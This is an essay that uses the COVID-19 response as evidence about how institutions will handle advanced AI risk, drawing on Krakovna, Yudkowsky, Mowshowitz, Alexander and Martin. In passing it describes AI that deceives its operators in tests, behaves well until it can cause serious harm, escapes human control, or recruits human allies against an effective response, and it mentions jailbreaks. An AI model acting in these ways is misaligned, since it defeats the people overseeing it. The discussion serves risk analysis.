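# The COVID-19 response as evidence about how society will handle AI risk

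## The argument that COVID-19 predicts how society will handle AI

The COVID-19 pandemic began in Wuhan, China, in December 2019 and reached most of the world within three months. In 2020, people who study the risks of advanced artificial intelligence (AI) began to use the response as evidence about how society will handle AI. They worry that "general AI", meaning systems with broadly human abilities or better, could escape human control or cause some other catastrophe. How likely that is depends partly on engineering and partly on what governments, companies, experts and the public do while the danger grows. Direct evidence about how they will act is thin, because no society has yet been through the whole process. Researchers could use the pandemic as a substitute because it was a global danger of a kind experts had warned about for years, and the public record shows, often to the day, who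 knew what and when they acted.

### Slow and fast takeoff

The comparison only makes sense if AI leaves people some time to respond. Researchers use "takeoff" for the transition from AI with little influence on the world to AI with overwhelming influence. In the philosopher Nick Bostrom's scheme, which the research group AI Impacts summarises, a fast takeoff lasts minutes to days, a moderate one months or years, and a slow one decades or centuries.

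Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, proposed an economic definition instead. He calls a takeoff slow if world output doubles over some complete four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19% a year. At 3% a year, which is closer to the world economy's usual rate, doubling takes about 23 years. Christiano's "slow" takeoff would therefore still be faster than anything in economic history, and it would probably count as moderate on Bostrom's timescale. In a fast takeoff, no four-year doubling comes first, and AI goes very suddenly from mattering rather little to mattering more than anything else.

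In *Takeoff speeds* (2018), Christiano argued that a slow takeoff is more likely. He reasoned that a somewhat worse version of a powerful AI is easier to build than the powerful AI itself, so somebody will build the worse version first, and that version alone would transform the world.

Many people find this reassuring because a gradual rise leaves time to find and fix faults. A textbook from the AI safety centre CeSIA gives the example of "jailbreaks", tricks that get a language model to ignore its safety rules. Today a developer who learns of a jailbreak can patch it in the next version, and this could continue in a slow takeoff. In a fast takeoff, developers might have to fix every such flaw before release, because the system could become too powerful to modify safely afterwards.

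### Krakovna's argument

Victoria Krakovna, an AI safety researcher at DeepMind, used the pandemic to attack this reassurance while the first wave was still under way. Krakovna's *Possible takeaways from the coronavirus pandemic for slow AI takeoff* (2020) is a short post, and she labelled it "fairly speculative". Its reasoning runs roughly as follows:

1. A slow takeoff is supposed to be safer because it gives institutions the chance to learn from experience, to act on warning signs, and to agree in good time that there is a serious problem.
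2. COVID-19 gave institutions the same chances.
3. Most of the world's institutions did not take them.
4. They are unlikely to do better with AI, a risk that is less tangible and less well understood than a pandemic.
5. So, unless institutions improve, nobody should expect a slow takeoff to go well by default.

Krakovna wrote that, without more competent institutions, it was not clear to her that a slow takeoff would be much safer than a fast one, though she did not claim it would be worse. She also allowed that the upheaval of a slow takeoff might lead to better institutions replacing those that cannot keep up, but it might equally cause chaos in which the old institutions fail before anyone has built new ones.

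The argument depends heavily on the fourth step, and Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, soon disputed how alike the two cases are. The second and third steps are easier to check because they are claims about what happened in 2020.

### January to March 2020

Two official reviews cover the period in detail. The World Health Organization (WHO) set up the international Independent Panel for Pandemic Preparedness and Response, whose chronology in *COVID-19* (2021) runs from the first cases to the end of March 2020. In Britain, a public inquiry under the retired judge Heather Hallett has been publishing its findings in parts since 2024. The part on political decisions came out in November 2025, after 166 witnesses had given oral evidence (UK Covid-19 Inquiry, *Inquiry publishes second report and 19 recommendations*, 2025). The British dates below are from the inquiry's *Module 2 Report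 'In Brief' summary*, and the case counts are from *How Taiwan, a non-WHO member, takes actions in response to COVID-19* (Su and Han, 2020).

| Date | Event | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 30 December 2019 | Wuhan's health commission sends hospitals two urgent notices about pneumonia of unknown origin | Independent Panel |
| 31 December | The WHO learns of the outbreak by three separate routes | Independent Panel |
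| 10–11 January 2020 | Chinese scientists have a working test reagent; the virus's full genetic sequence becomes public | Independent Panel |
| 30 January | The WHO declares a Public Health Emergency of International Concern | Independent Panel |
| 11–12 March | The WHO calls the outbreak a pandemic; more than 100 countries and territories have reported 125,260 cases and 4,613 deaths | Su and Han |
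| 16 March | The UK government advises self-isolation, household quarantine and social distancing | UK Covid-19 Inquiry |
| 23 March | The UK imposes a mandatory lockdown | UK Covid-19 Inquiry |

Early reports from China gave governments an excuse for hesitating in mid-January. *Comparing the Scope and Efficacy of COVID-19 Response Strategies in 16 Countries* recounts that on 11 January an expert whom Beijing had sent to Wuhan announced that the spread was "controlled", and the city's health commission reported no evidence that the virus passed between people. Counting from 30 January is fairer, and from then the UK took 46 days to issue its first general restrictions and 53 to lock down. Krakovna's estimate that Western countries had "at least a month" of warning was therefore cautious for the UK.

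### Learning from experience

The obvious precedent for COVID-19 was SARS, another new coronavirus, which in 2003 reached 29 countries and territories, infected 8,096 people and killed 774. Health workers contained it by screening and isolating the sick. That worked because people with SARS did not pass on the virus until several days after their symptoms began. Krakovna's point is that institutions did learn from SARS, but could not carry the lessons over to a virus that people spread before they feel ill. (She also listed "higher virulence" among the differences. If virulence means harm per infection, that is a slip. SARS killed nearly one in ten known patients, and COVID-19 fewer than four in a hundred confirmed cases by 12 March 2020.)

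The Independent Panel was harsher than Krakovna. Experts already understood after SARS that a fast-moving pathogen able to spread without symptoms would be much deadlier, so they had foreseen the difference that made the old methods fail. Since the influenza pandemic of 2009, at least 11 high-level panels and commissions had made recommendations in 16 reports, but governments never carried out most of the recommendations. Cost does not explain this inaction well. A commission in 2016 proposed spending an extra $4.5 billion a year on preparedness, which comes to $450 billion over a century. It estimated that pandemics could cost more than $6 trillion in that time.

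SARS led governments to speed up the adoption of new International Health Regulations, the treaty rules on reporting and containing outbreaks. But the regulations also set conditions that the WHO's head had to meet before acting on an emergency, so part of this reform slowed the response to a later outbreak.

Many governments also believed that they had learned. The Panel compared several official and academic scores of national preparedness with what happened in 2020 and found that they did not predict which countries would do well. The United States scored highest overall on one of them, the Global Health Security Index. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry found that a widely held view that Britain was well prepared made it harder for ministers to see the threat.

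For AI, the earlier outbreaks correspond to the weaker systems that people will have used, and had trouble with, before general AI arrives. Krakovna expects general AI to differ from these systems in ways that make the old remedies hard to transfer. Patching jailbreaks is one remedy that might not transfer. Like isolating SARS patients, it depends on the problem becoming visible before it does much harm, so it would fail with a system that behaved well until it could do serious damage. AI researchers have described this possibility for years, but judging by SARS, describing a danger in advance does not get people to prepare for it.

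### Acting on warning signs

Krakovna said that Western governments could have stocked up on protective equipment and built testing capacity in February 2020. Most did neither. There is now a detailed record of what Britain did on both.

The latest findings on testing are in the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Test, trace and isolate (Module 7) Report* (2026), published on 19 November. According to Hits Radio's *UK Covid Inquiry*, a news summary of the findings, Britain had a reliable test in January 2020 but lacked coordinated laboratory capacity, and widespread community testing had stopped by March. According to evidence before the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2025), national capacity was 2,100 tests a day on 8 March, around 5,000 in mid-March and 10,949 on 27 March, four days after the lockdown began.

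The shortage of tests left patients undiagnosed and prevented ministers from seeing how far the virus had spread. It was not clear until 13 March that there were several times more cases than officials had estimated. By neglecting an earlier warning, the government had made it harder to notice later ones.

The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Procurement (Module 5) Report* (July 2026) covers protective equipment. Its most quoted figure, reported in The Irish Times' *UK wasted €11bn on defective or unused PPE during pandemic* (2026), is the €11 billion the UK wasted on defective or unused items. Late buying cannot account for all of that waste, and Hallett also criticised a fast track for suppliers with contacts among ministers. Still, the sum is large compared with the cost of what Krakovna called "cheap preventative measures".

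The Panel wrote in its summary of *COVID-19* (2021) that too many countries took a "wait and see" approach in the month after the emergency declaration, when aggressive containment could have forestalled the pandemic. It called February 2020 "a lost month", and Hallett used the same words four years later, as quoted in RTHK's *UK Covid inquiry says lockdown delay cost 23,000 lives* (2025). She also estimated that if the March lockdown had come one week earlier, first-wave deaths in England up to 1 July 2020 would have been 48% lower, or about 23,000 fewer.

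A week can matter that much because an unchecked epidemic grows exponentially. If infections double every three or four days, waiting a week leaves roughly four times as many people infected when the measures start. The 23,000 figure is a modelled estimate, so the exact number is uncertain, but it is hard to dispute that acting earlier would have reduced deaths. Hallett also found that earlier voluntary measures might have shortened the mandatory lockdown that governments were reluctant to impose, or made it unnecessary.

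However, the Panel acknowledged that it had the benefit of hindsight and that officials had decided under great uncertainty. The failure was also not universal. Krakovna herself noted how much governments varied in their response to the warnings, and a minority did act in February.

The AI counterpart of the weeks after the Wuhan outbreak would be an incident such as a system deceiving its operators in a test or doing limited harm in use. Krakovna reasons from the easier case to the harder one. Pandemics were a recognised danger with a long history, the harm was concrete, and masks and test kits were affordable. If institutions failed under those conditions, there is little reason to expect them to act promptly on a danger that many people still regard as hypothetical, where the precaution may be to hold back a profitable product.

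### Agreeing that there is a problem

As late as March 2020, people were dismissing the virus as "overblown" and "just like the flu". Anyone who wanted to act in time had to do so before others agreed, and risked looking hysterical. Krakovna saw the same problem in AI, where people who dismiss the risks are taken for prudent sceptics and those who want early action seem to be panicking.

She tied this to a well-known claim by Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), that AI has no fire alarm. Yudkowsky's *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017) begins with a 1968 experiment in which the psychologists Latané and Darley had students fill out a questionnaire in a room that slowly filled with smoke. Of eight groups of three students, five neither reacted to the smoke nor reported it, even when it made them cough. Students who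 were alone responded 75% of the time, but students sitting with two actors who feigned indifference responded only 10% of the time.

Yudkowsky thinks people in a group hold back more from fear of looking foolish than from doubt about the fire. A fire alarm makes it no longer embarrassing to leave the building, because everyone hears it and knows that everyone else has heard it. It does this even though it is weaker evidence of fire than smoke under a door, since most alarms are false.

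He argued that nothing will do this for general AI, because every sign of its approach will stay open to dispute. Even the people closest to a breakthrough tend to misjudge it. In 1901, two years before they flew, Wilbur Wright told his brother that powered flight was fifty years away. In 1939, Enrico Fermi was 90% confident that a chain reaction in uranium was impossible, and three years later he was in charge of the first one. With AI, people also tend to decide that whatever a machine has just managed was never real intelligence. Yudkowsky partly defends this habit, because when a machine does something impressive-sounding, the reason is often that the task turned out to have a simple shortcut. The doubters are therefore often right about the particular case, so no single case settles the matter. According to a passage reprinted in MIRI's *October 2017 Newsletter* (2017), people who wait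 for an alarm will "Not act until it's too late to help much, in the best case".

Yudkowsky was writing about how hard it is to tell that general AI is near. Krakovna extended the idea to a slow takeoff. She expected that even years of increasingly capable systems would not settle the argument, because the goalposts would keep moving and the risks would keep seeming overblown until it was too late to deal with them.

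The pandemic is an awkward test of this claim, because pandemics do have a fire alarm. The WHO's emergency declaration is "the loudest alarm" the organisation can sound, according to the Panel, as quoted in the development magazine D+C, yet "most countries did not seem to get that message". If fear of embarrassment were the main obstacle, the declaration should have removed it. Perhaps too few people outside public health knew what the declaration meant for it to work as a fire alarm. Or perhaps governments were less afraid of looking foolish than of what they would lose by acting. The second explanation would weaken Yudkowsky's psychological account, and it would be a worse sign for AI, since it implies that even an official alarm might change little.

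Governments did come to agree, and quickly once they started. By 23 March, 174 countries, territories and areas had restricted travel, according to *Canada's response to international travel during COVID-19 pandemic*. The virus was already present in most of them by then.

### Krakovna's second look

In the winter of 2021–22, after the Omicron variant had spread, Krakovna added a comment to her post that generally endorsed its original claims and listed new failures. The UK had delayed locking down against the Alpha variant in late 2020 because politicians did not want to "cancel Christmas", though everyone knew by then that early lockdowns work better. Countries including Canada and the UK imposed travel bans when Omicron was already spreading inside their borders. Experts and officials took a long time to agree that masks mattered and that the virus travels through the air, and safety efforts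 in many buildings still focused on disinfecting surfaces. She also thought there was a real possibility that the virus had escaped from a laboratory, which made the pandemic a warning about gain-of-function research (experiments that give a pathogen new or stronger abilities). She knew of no significant new initiative to ban such research.

But she had also seen governments generally move faster against Omicron than against the original virus, which gave her "some hope" that institutions get better at heeding warnings with practice. If so, they might learn from smaller AI disasters how to respond to larger ones.

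The UK Covid-19 Inquiry partly supports her view, though it places the improvement earlier. Hallett called the Alpha wave "entirely foreseeable" and found that all four UK governments had again waited until infections were critical. By the time Delta emerged in March 2021, they had learned, and they delayed reopening so that more people could get vaccinated first. Hallett was less positive about the response to Omicron, when the governments took a risk that would have been disastrous if the variant had been as severe as earlier ones. Even with a less severe variant, the UK counted over 30,000 deaths with COVID-19 from November 2021 to June 2022.

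Practice did help, but it took about a year and two deadly waves of the same disease. Krakovna similarly limited her hope to warning signs that resemble ones institutions have met before. Institutions could learn from AI incidents in this way only if the early ones were survivable and the later ones were similar enough to them.

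## Why some institutions failed and others did not

Krakovna takes the failures of early 2020 as a guide to how institutions will treat AI, but how good a guide they are depends on what caused them. If an accident in one laboratory kept the United States from testing for the virus, we can learn little from it about AI. If large agencies generally put avoiding blame ahead of getting results, the agencies that deal with AI will probably do so too. American testing is a useful case for comparing these explanations because it failed even though the country had plenty of money, scientists and laboratories.

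### American testing in February 2020

The United States confirmed its first case on 20 January 2020. By then German researchers had designed a test and the WHO had published their method, but the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the federal public health agency, developed its own test. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical products, authorised the CDC's test for emergency use on 4 February. The CDC began shipping kits to public health laboratories within days.

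Most of the laboratories could not use the CDC's test kits. Before testing patients, staff try a kit on samples that contain no virus, and at many laboratories one of the kit's three components reacted to these samples. Laboratories without a working kit had to send their patients' samples to the CDC in Atlanta and wait for the results. CDC scientists later blamed the faulty kits on contamination and a design flaw.

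Many university and hospital laboratories knew how to make such a test and could have filled the gap. The FDA did not usually regulate tests that laboratories made for their own use, but once the health secretary had declared an emergency, they needed its authorisation before using a coronavirus test on patients. The CDC also told doctors to test almost no one except people who had travelled to China or been in contact with a known patient, so doctors were very unlikely to notice the virus spreading locally.

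In Seattle, the infectious disease researcher Helen Chu had nasal swabs from an influenza study and asked to test them for the new virus. Officials refused because her laboratory lacked certification for clinical work and the participants had not consented to this use. Her team began testing them anyway on 25 February and soon found the virus in a teenager who had not travelled, but regulators told the team to stop.

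On 26 February, the FDA let laboratories leave out the faulty component. On 29 February, 25 days after authorising the CDC's kit, it let certified laboratories use their own tests while it reviewed them. At the growth rate that made a single week matter so much in Britain, an unchecked epidemic grows at least 75-fold in 25 days. By 29 February, the CDC had tested fewer than 500 people, not counting those flown home from abroad. South Korea used an emergency procedure, adopted after a 2015 outbreak of another coronavirus, MERS, to authorise its first commercial test on 4 February, the same day the FDA authorised the CDC's. It tested tens of thousands of people before the end of the month.

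The first kit failed because of an accident, but the country then went more than three weeks without a replacement because of rules that all had sensible purposes. The FDA wanted to keep unreliable tests away from patients, the CDC was rationing a scarce test, and the consent rules protected the people in Chu's study. Officials kept applying these rules after the harm from doing so had become enormous.

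### Blame and procedure

Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger and former trader, wrote long weekly posts about the pandemic that many people in AI safety read on LessWrong, a forum about reasoning and AI. Around the start of June 2020, he summarized his views and argued that officials in most countries were trying to avoid blame over the next week or two and had stopped trying to solve the problem. He called many of their measures sacrifices to the gods, meaning that officials imposed real hardship so that nobody could accuse them of doing nothing, and did not care whether it did any physical good. One of his examples was the constant disinfecting of surfaces, which continued even though, by his account, nobody had found a concrete case of infection from a surface.

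This fits the testing failure fairly well. An FDA official who approves a bad test can expect blame for its wrong results, but one who holds up a good test is much less likely to be blamed, because nobody can name the people it would have saved. Mowshowitz accused the FDA of constantly obstructing tests and said this was how the agency normally worked.

By 25 June, positive tests in the American South had risen from 75,787 to 107,221 in a week. President Trump had told a rally that he had asked his people to slow testing down because it found more cases, and he later denied that this was a joke. In his weekly post that day, Mowshowitz concluded more broadly that "our civilization is profoundly inadequate" and had lost its ability to do things. He thought decision-makers had stopped paying attention to physical facts and no longer even admitted that such facts mattered.

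The wording recalls "civilizational inadequacy", the thesis that society often fails at important tasks that are within its means. Yudkowsky relies on that thesis when he predicts how humanity will handle AI. Mowshowitz's post was about the American epidemic, and his readers applied it to AI. In a later forum argument about AI, one commenter cited the COVID posts as grounds for rejecting even the view that government policy had been partly competent. Governments had passed up the big opportunities, such as deliberately infecting volunteers to speed up vaccine trials, and the commenter thought that if they also missed the big things with AI, doing the small ones well would hardly matter.

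### Acting without proof

In *A Failure, But Not Of Prediction* (2020), Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist who blogs about science and reasoning, was less sure that anyone could have seen the pandemic coming, because the best forecasters had missed it. On 20 February the "superforecasters", people whom the psychologist Philip Tetlock had identified as unusually accurate, gave only a 3% chance that there would be more than 200,000 cases a month later, which is what happened. Alexander therefore blamed officials and journalists for demanding proof before they would act, rather than for failing to predict the pandemic.

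Alexander wanted them to reason that a precaution is worth taking if it costs less than the probability of the disaster multiplied by the loss it would prevent. If the loss is $1 trillion, a 3% chance of it justifies spending up to $30 billion to avert it. Alexander had once surveyed a forum where many members had paid to have their brains frozen after death, in the hope of being revived. They put the chance of success at 12%, while a comparison group with no interest in the idea put it at 15%. Both groups thought it would probably fail, but the forum members thought a 12% chance was worth the price.

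Alexander explained the official advice against masks in the same way. He had suspected the CDC of lying to save masks for health workers, but found that it had given the same advice for ten years. There were few good randomised trials of masks, and medicine tends to treat an unproven measure as one that does not work. This habit protects patients from quack cures, but Alexander thought that in a pandemic, an 80% chance that masks helped should have been enough to recommend them, given how little they cost.

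Following Alexander's advice would produce false alarms. He praised the sociologist Zeynep Tufekci for telling people to prepare in February 2020. She had given a similar warning about Ebola in 2014, quoting a CDC projection of a million cases, but there were about 30,000. Alexander doesn't blame her for this, because her point was that it might happen. But an agency that acts on every 10% risk will seem to have panicked nine times out of ten, and its critics will hold that against it.

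Alexander's later essay, *WebMD, And The Tragedy Of Legible Expertise* (2021), helps to explain why agencies don't behave like Tufekci. A blogger such as Mowshowitz only has to be right, whereas the director of the CDC also has to keep her job. Alexander imagines the two of them reading the same papers on whether the virus is airborne. Mowshowitz says that it probably is. The director hears from a senator that announcing this would bankrupt industries in his state, and from a congressman that one more mistake will end her career. She also owes a favour to a dean whose university produced one of the opposing papers. She therefore announces that the evidence is not quite strong enough yet.

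Alexander calls expertise "legible" when a stranger can recognise it, for example from someone's office or title. Only legible experts can move a whole country, so everyone with something at stake tries to influence them. His follow-up, *journalism and legible expertise*, adds that experts can more easily post an opinion on Twitter than get it onto the front page of a newspaper, partly because they are wary of reporters.

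Alexander and Mowshowitz described similar incentives, but Alexander was more forgiving and expected less from a change of personnel. His household locked down two weeks before the official order, but workplaces and schools stayed open until officials closed them, so he thought the officials had done something useful that no blogger could. He predicted that if the president put Mowshowitz in charge of the CDC, Mowshowitz would either learn to play politics and lose his advantage, or offend so many people that he lost the job or the president lost too much support. If people tore the institutions down, Alexander expected power to go to whoever pursued it most brutally.

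Neither essay draws a lesson about AI. The British magazine UnHerd applied the first to government, quoting a forecaster who said that ministers should prepare for the 95% outcome, not the 50% one. That reasoning extends easily to AI. In 2020 several well-known estimates put the risk of an AI catastrophe at about 10% or somewhat less. An official who waits for proof will take that to mean "probably not", and the head of an AI agency who doesn't wait will also have to deal with senators.

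### Politics

Wei Dai, a computer engineer long active in discussions of AI risk, collected those estimates in a reply to Krakovna's post. He was more pessimistic than she was, predicting that AI risk would become a political issue and that a dangerous AI would find it very easy to recruit human "allies" to help prevent an effective response. He argued that more competent institutions would then require large reforms of democratic politics, because everybody already knows that politics works badly and someone would already have made any easy fixes. Krakovna agreed that improving institutions is generally very hard, but said that the pandemic had changed her own estimate of AI risk only a little.

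The pandemic supports the first half of Dai's prediction. By June 2020 masks had become a political issue in the United States, even though a virus cannot reward people who oppose efforts to contain it. AI systems can make money for their supporters and argue on their own behalf, so they should find allies more easily.

Even the lessons of the pandemic are politically disputed. According to *Pandemic Exposes a Deeper Sickness as Covid Lays Bare Authoritarian Impulses*, a New York Sun review of a book by the Princeton scholars Stephen Macedo and Frances Lee, people stifled dissent by turning policy disagreements into moral ones. The Brownstone Institute, which opposed lockdowns, brings a similar complaint to the AI debate. Its *How a Techno-Optimist Became a Grave Skeptic* argues that governments and experts relied on worst-case models, ignored competing views and rarely admitted error. Someone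 who reads 2020 this way will distrust a government that acts on a 10% risk, as Alexander wanted governments to do.

### Countries that did well early

Taiwan began checking passengers from Wuhan on 31 December 2019 and opened a central command centre on 20 January. By the end of 2020, COVID-19 had killed seven people there, in a population of more than 23 million. Australia kept infections low for most of two years. By mid-2022, COVID-19 had killed about 370 of every million Australians and about 3,000 of every million Americans.

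Commenters on Mowshowitz's June 2020 post doubted his diagnosis that civilization was at fault, because Europe had done much better than the United States by that summer. A defender replied that Mowshowitz had meant one particular civilization. An objector answered that this narrower claim could not support a forecast about AI, because Yudkowsky's thesis is about humanity in general (one of his examples is Japan's monetary policy), and one country's failings do not show how humanity will handle AI.

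The objector was right about the thesis, but the objection may matter less for a forecast, because the companies with the most capable AI systems are mostly American. Also, Taiwan could protect itself from a virus by controlling its borders, but border controls would not protect it from a powerful AI that another country had failed to control.

In 2022, a commenter on Christiano's post about his agreements and disagreements with Yudkowsky argued that a bad response to AI is not inevitable, because governments' responses to COVID-19 varied. A good early response was only a standard deviation or two better than a typical one, the commenter said, and the governments that did well were made up of ordinary people. A sceptic replied that this gives hope only if the causes of the good responses will also be present for AI. If Taiwan did well because it remembered SARS, its success is little comfort,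 since no country will remember an earlier AI disaster.

The first commenter then named five things that seemed to have made a difference:

- an adviser with a good understanding of the problem, in place when the politicians panicked
- experience with SARS
- how far people trusted institutions, compared with their neighbours' opinions
- technological capacity
- a government's ability to carry out many things in a short time

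The commenter thought that the adviser and the technology could turn out better with AI than they had with COVID-19, that SARS was irrelevant to AI, and that the other two could go either way.

Experience with SARS helped, but it does not fully explain why some countries responded better than others. *experts shmexperts* (2020), a post on a computer science blog, had already remarked that the countries that bungled their early response were especially those that had not learned from SARS. However, the commenter's list of early successes also included New Zealand, Iceland and Czechia, which had no serious SARS outbreak. Canada, where SARS killed 44 people, did not respond as Taiwan did and benefited little from its experience. Other causes may also have mattered, although nobody in the exchange measured how much each one contributed.

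The sceptic's second argument is harder to answer. Like Krakovna, the sceptic considered COVID-19 the easier problem, and added that a virus does not plan against the people fighting it. If most governments still did badly, a few successes are weak evidence about how governments will handle AI. The reply was that policymakers had been very confused about exponential growth, some for a year. COVID-19 also never threatened the existence of states, and governments might take AI more seriously if they came to believe that AI did.

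### Operation Warp Speed

The United States did much better at making vaccines than at testing. The Trump administration announced Operation Warp Speed on 15 May 2020, eleven weeks after the FDA relaxed its rules on tests. The programme backed several companies developing different kinds of vaccine. It paid for factories to start production before the trials finished so that doses would be ready if a vaccine worked, at the risk of losing the money if it failed. Moderna began its final trial on 27 July. Pfizer and its partner BioNTech paid for their own development but had a government order for 100 million doses, worth $1.95 billion. The FDA authorised Pfizer's vaccine on 11 December and Moderna's a week later. In the trials, each prevented about 95% of symptomatic cases.

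Distribution was slower. Officials had aimed to vaccinate 20 million people by the end of December, but fewer than 3 million had received a dose by then.

About two weeks after Warp Speed launched, Mowshowitz wrote that a society that cared would have a vaccine within a few months, but that this one did not care and so would not. The first vaccine arrived a little over six months later. That is slower than he thought possible, but it is hard to reconcile with the claim that the country has lost its ability to do things. The narrower claim about blame fits the evidence better. For testing, the country depended on a single supplier, and the officials who could have allowed others gained nothing by approving them. Warp Speed had several suppliers, and its leaders had one goal and could expect credit for reaching it.

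Taiwan's record was almost the reverse. Only about 1% of its people had received a vaccine dose when a large outbreak began in May 2021, and hundreds died. So a government can be good at one task and bad at another, and anyone making a forecast about AI has to specify the task. Warp Speed is a good model for paying companies to develop safety techniques quickly, but a poor one for getting them to delay a product, because the vaccine makers wanted to do what the government was paying them for.

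### The critics' own record

Mowshowitz and his readers judged the authorities harshly, so their own record is worth checking too. Denmark suspended AstraZeneca's vaccine on 11 March 2021 after reports of rare blood clots, and several other countries did the same. A week later Mowshowitz called the suspensions "ludicrously stupid several times over". He wrote that blood clots were no more common after vaccination than would be expected without it, and that the vaccine would be well worth taking even if it had caused all of them.

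He was right about blood clots in general, but the worry was about an unusual combination of clots and low platelet counts in younger people. The Danish Medicines Agency's *Status on the drug regulatory authorities' investigation of blood clots after vaccination* (2021), published the same day as his post, called the vaccine generally safe but did not rule out that it caused this condition. On 7 April the European regulator concluded that a link was possible, as the Danish Health Authority's *Review of the COVID-19 vaccine from AstraZeneca* (2021) reported.

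Denmark then stopped using the vaccine altogether. In *Denmark continues its vaccine rollout without the COVID-19 vaccine from AstraZeneca*, the Danish Health Authority cited the possible link, and also that Denmark had its epidemic under control and had other vaccines. The news agency UNB quoted the authority's head, Søren Brostrøm, as saying he would not hesitate to use the vaccine in a violent outbreak if fewer people were vaccinated.

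The Danes weighed the trade-offs under uncertainty and reached an answer that depended on the circumstances, which is close to what Alexander had asked of officials. Mowshowitz had compared the vaccine with no vaccine, but the Danes could compare it with a somewhat later dose of a different one. Mowshowitz's defenders argued that the suspensions had damaged trust in vaccines across Europe, and that one disputed decision matters little compared with the failure to develop vaccines faster. Both points may be true, but the episode shows that an agency can look foolish to a well-informed outsider and still have weighed the trade-offs correctly.

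Some people also cite LessWrong's early alarm about COVID-19 as a reason to trust its members about AI. A critic who later read the forum's posts in date order found little sign of foresight. Members sounded really worried only in the last days of February, and the most prominent warning appeared on the 28th. By then, the New York Times had already reported, on 2 February, that many experts expected a pandemic. On 25 February the CDC had told Americans that "disruption to everyday life may be severe", and San Francisco had declared an emergency.

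Dominic Cummings, then the British prime minister's chief adviser, however, credited writers from this community with convincing him that British policy had to change. Alexander gave his own performance a B-minus, and the critic doubted that the bloggers had been decisive, since more than 200 scientists were publicly demanding tougher measures by 14 March. Gregory Lewis, a biosecurity researcher with a medical background, thought the British government's scientific advisers had been weeks ahead of the discussion among effective altruists, whose movement overlaps heavily with LessWrong.

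So the claim to special foresight is weak and should carry little weight in arguments about AI. But this doesn't make the institutions look any better. When the CDC issued its warning on 25 February, most public health laboratories still had no working test, and other laboratories still needed the FDA's permission to use their own. At least some officials knew enough to be alarmed, yet the FDA's rules stayed in place for several more days.

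## What happens once the danger is visible

In early March 2020, most Europeans, including officials, thought a full national lockdown was infeasible. By the end of the month, much of the continent was under one. A forecast of how society will handle AI risk has to account for both the delay and the reversal. It also has to account for what came later, because a society can react strongly to an emergency and still do little to prevent the next one.

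### Forecasts that were too pessimistic

Sammy Martin, a LessWrong contributor, treated the outbreak as a rehearsal from early on. On 27 February 2020 the forecasting site Metaculus gave a 19% chance that the virus would spread to billions of people, and Martin wrote that humanity might one day face similar odds of a fast AI takeoff a few months ahead. In *Coronavirus as a test-run for X-risks* (Martin, 2020), written that June, he compared what he and others had expected with what had happened. ("X-risks" are existential risks, which could end humanity or permanently ruin its future.) He agreed with Krakovna that governments had prepared badly and moved slowly, and he had expected as much. But he had not expected them, or the public, to react so strongly once they did react. Many others had made the same mistake:

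- On 1 March, Wei Dai predicted that half the world would catch the virus and that 190 to 760 million people would eventually die. By the time Martin wrote, the forecasting company Good Judgment put the chance of more than 80 million deaths at 1%.
- On 19 March, the economist Robin Hanson warned governments not to have high hopes if they copied only "a few surface features" of China's policy. Two months later, countries from New Zealand to Germany had suppressed their first waves by copying some of it.
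- Behavioural scientists advising the British government were nearly certain that the public would not obey a strict lockdown. Compliance turned out higher than expected, and hospital admissions fell to 13% of their peak.
- British government modellers expected London to run out of intensive care beds, and it did not.

Some of the error came from overestimating how severe the disease was. Early data suggested that 10–20% of infected people would need a hospital, but Martin later calculated about 2.3% for Britain. Dai's range implied that 5–20% of infected people would die, which was far too high whatever governments did. Martin replied that errors about severity cannot explain the mistaken forecasts of how many people would catch the virus or which measures governments would dare to take.

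The infection forecasts look less wrong now than they did in June 2020. According to *Humanity Learned Almost Nothing From COVID-19*, a LessWrong post written almost six years after the pandemic began, practically everyone alive has since caught the virus, and excess deaths have passed 25 million. That death toll is still only about an eighth of Dai's lower figure. The strong reaction mostly delayed infections, which saved many lives by letting people get vaccinated first.

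### The Morituri Nolumus Mori effect

Martin claimed that governments and individuals react to visible danger more strongly than the forecasters had expected, even where they plan badly, but that they cannot keep this up once the threat stops being imminent. He called this the "Morituri Nolumus Mori effect", after a joke in a Terry Pratchett novel; the Latin means "we who are about to die don't want to". He thought this was mostly compatible with Mowshowitz's view of governments, since fear can partly substitute for planning.

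His best evidence is the reproduction number, R, the average number of people each infected person infects. An outbreak grows while R is above 1 and shrinks while it is below. Without countermeasures, R was 3 or 4. Wuhan got it down to 0.4, and the European lockdowns got it down to between 0.6 and 0.8. In the United States, which had no coordinated national response, R stayed strangely close to 1 for months.

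Martin adopted an explanation that Alexander and Mowshowitz had both suggested. When cases rise, people get frightened and stay at home, officials add restrictions, and R falls. When cases drop, people relax and R climbs. The number of new cases holds steady only when R is 1, so R keeps returning there. Five weeks after his post, Martin added that the American R had since swung around 1 and come back to it. He thought this might be the first disaster to produce such feedback, because it requires a danger that unfolds over months and a public that can follow it almost daily.

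An R of 1 is a poor result, since people keep catching the virus at the same rate. But Martin argued that foresight adds to the effect of fear, so if fear alone brings R down to about 1, a government that plans even slightly ahead can push it below 1.

Whether a late reaction is enough also depends on the threat. Suppose that a frightened population cuts transmission by 70%, and that 1,000 people are infected when it does so:

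| R before the reaction | R after a 70% cut | Cut needed to bring R to 1 | New infections five rounds later |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.6 | 50% | about 80 |
| 3 | 0.9 | 67% | about 590 |
| 8 | 2.4 | 88% | about 80,000 |

People behave identically in all three rows. Martin made the same point without the arithmetic. He said that if R had started at 1.5 to 2, the measures of March 2020 would have worked perfectly, even though governments weren't taking the threat seriously three weeks earlier, and that if it had started at 8, they would clearly have failed. COVID-19 was close to the borderline. With an R of 3, a 70% cut in transmission ends the outbreak but a 65% cut does not, which may partly explain why modest differences in policy produced such different results.

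### Martin's AI scenario

Martin imagined an AI takeoff lasting a couple of years, in which some warning sign gets slightly worse every day and most people ignore the safety researchers who point to it. Nobody learns from smaller disasters, as happened with SARS. Governments and newspapers say there is nothing to worry about. Then attitudes change suddenly, for no obvious reason, and governments ban or restrict AI development either just before the crisis or slightly too late.

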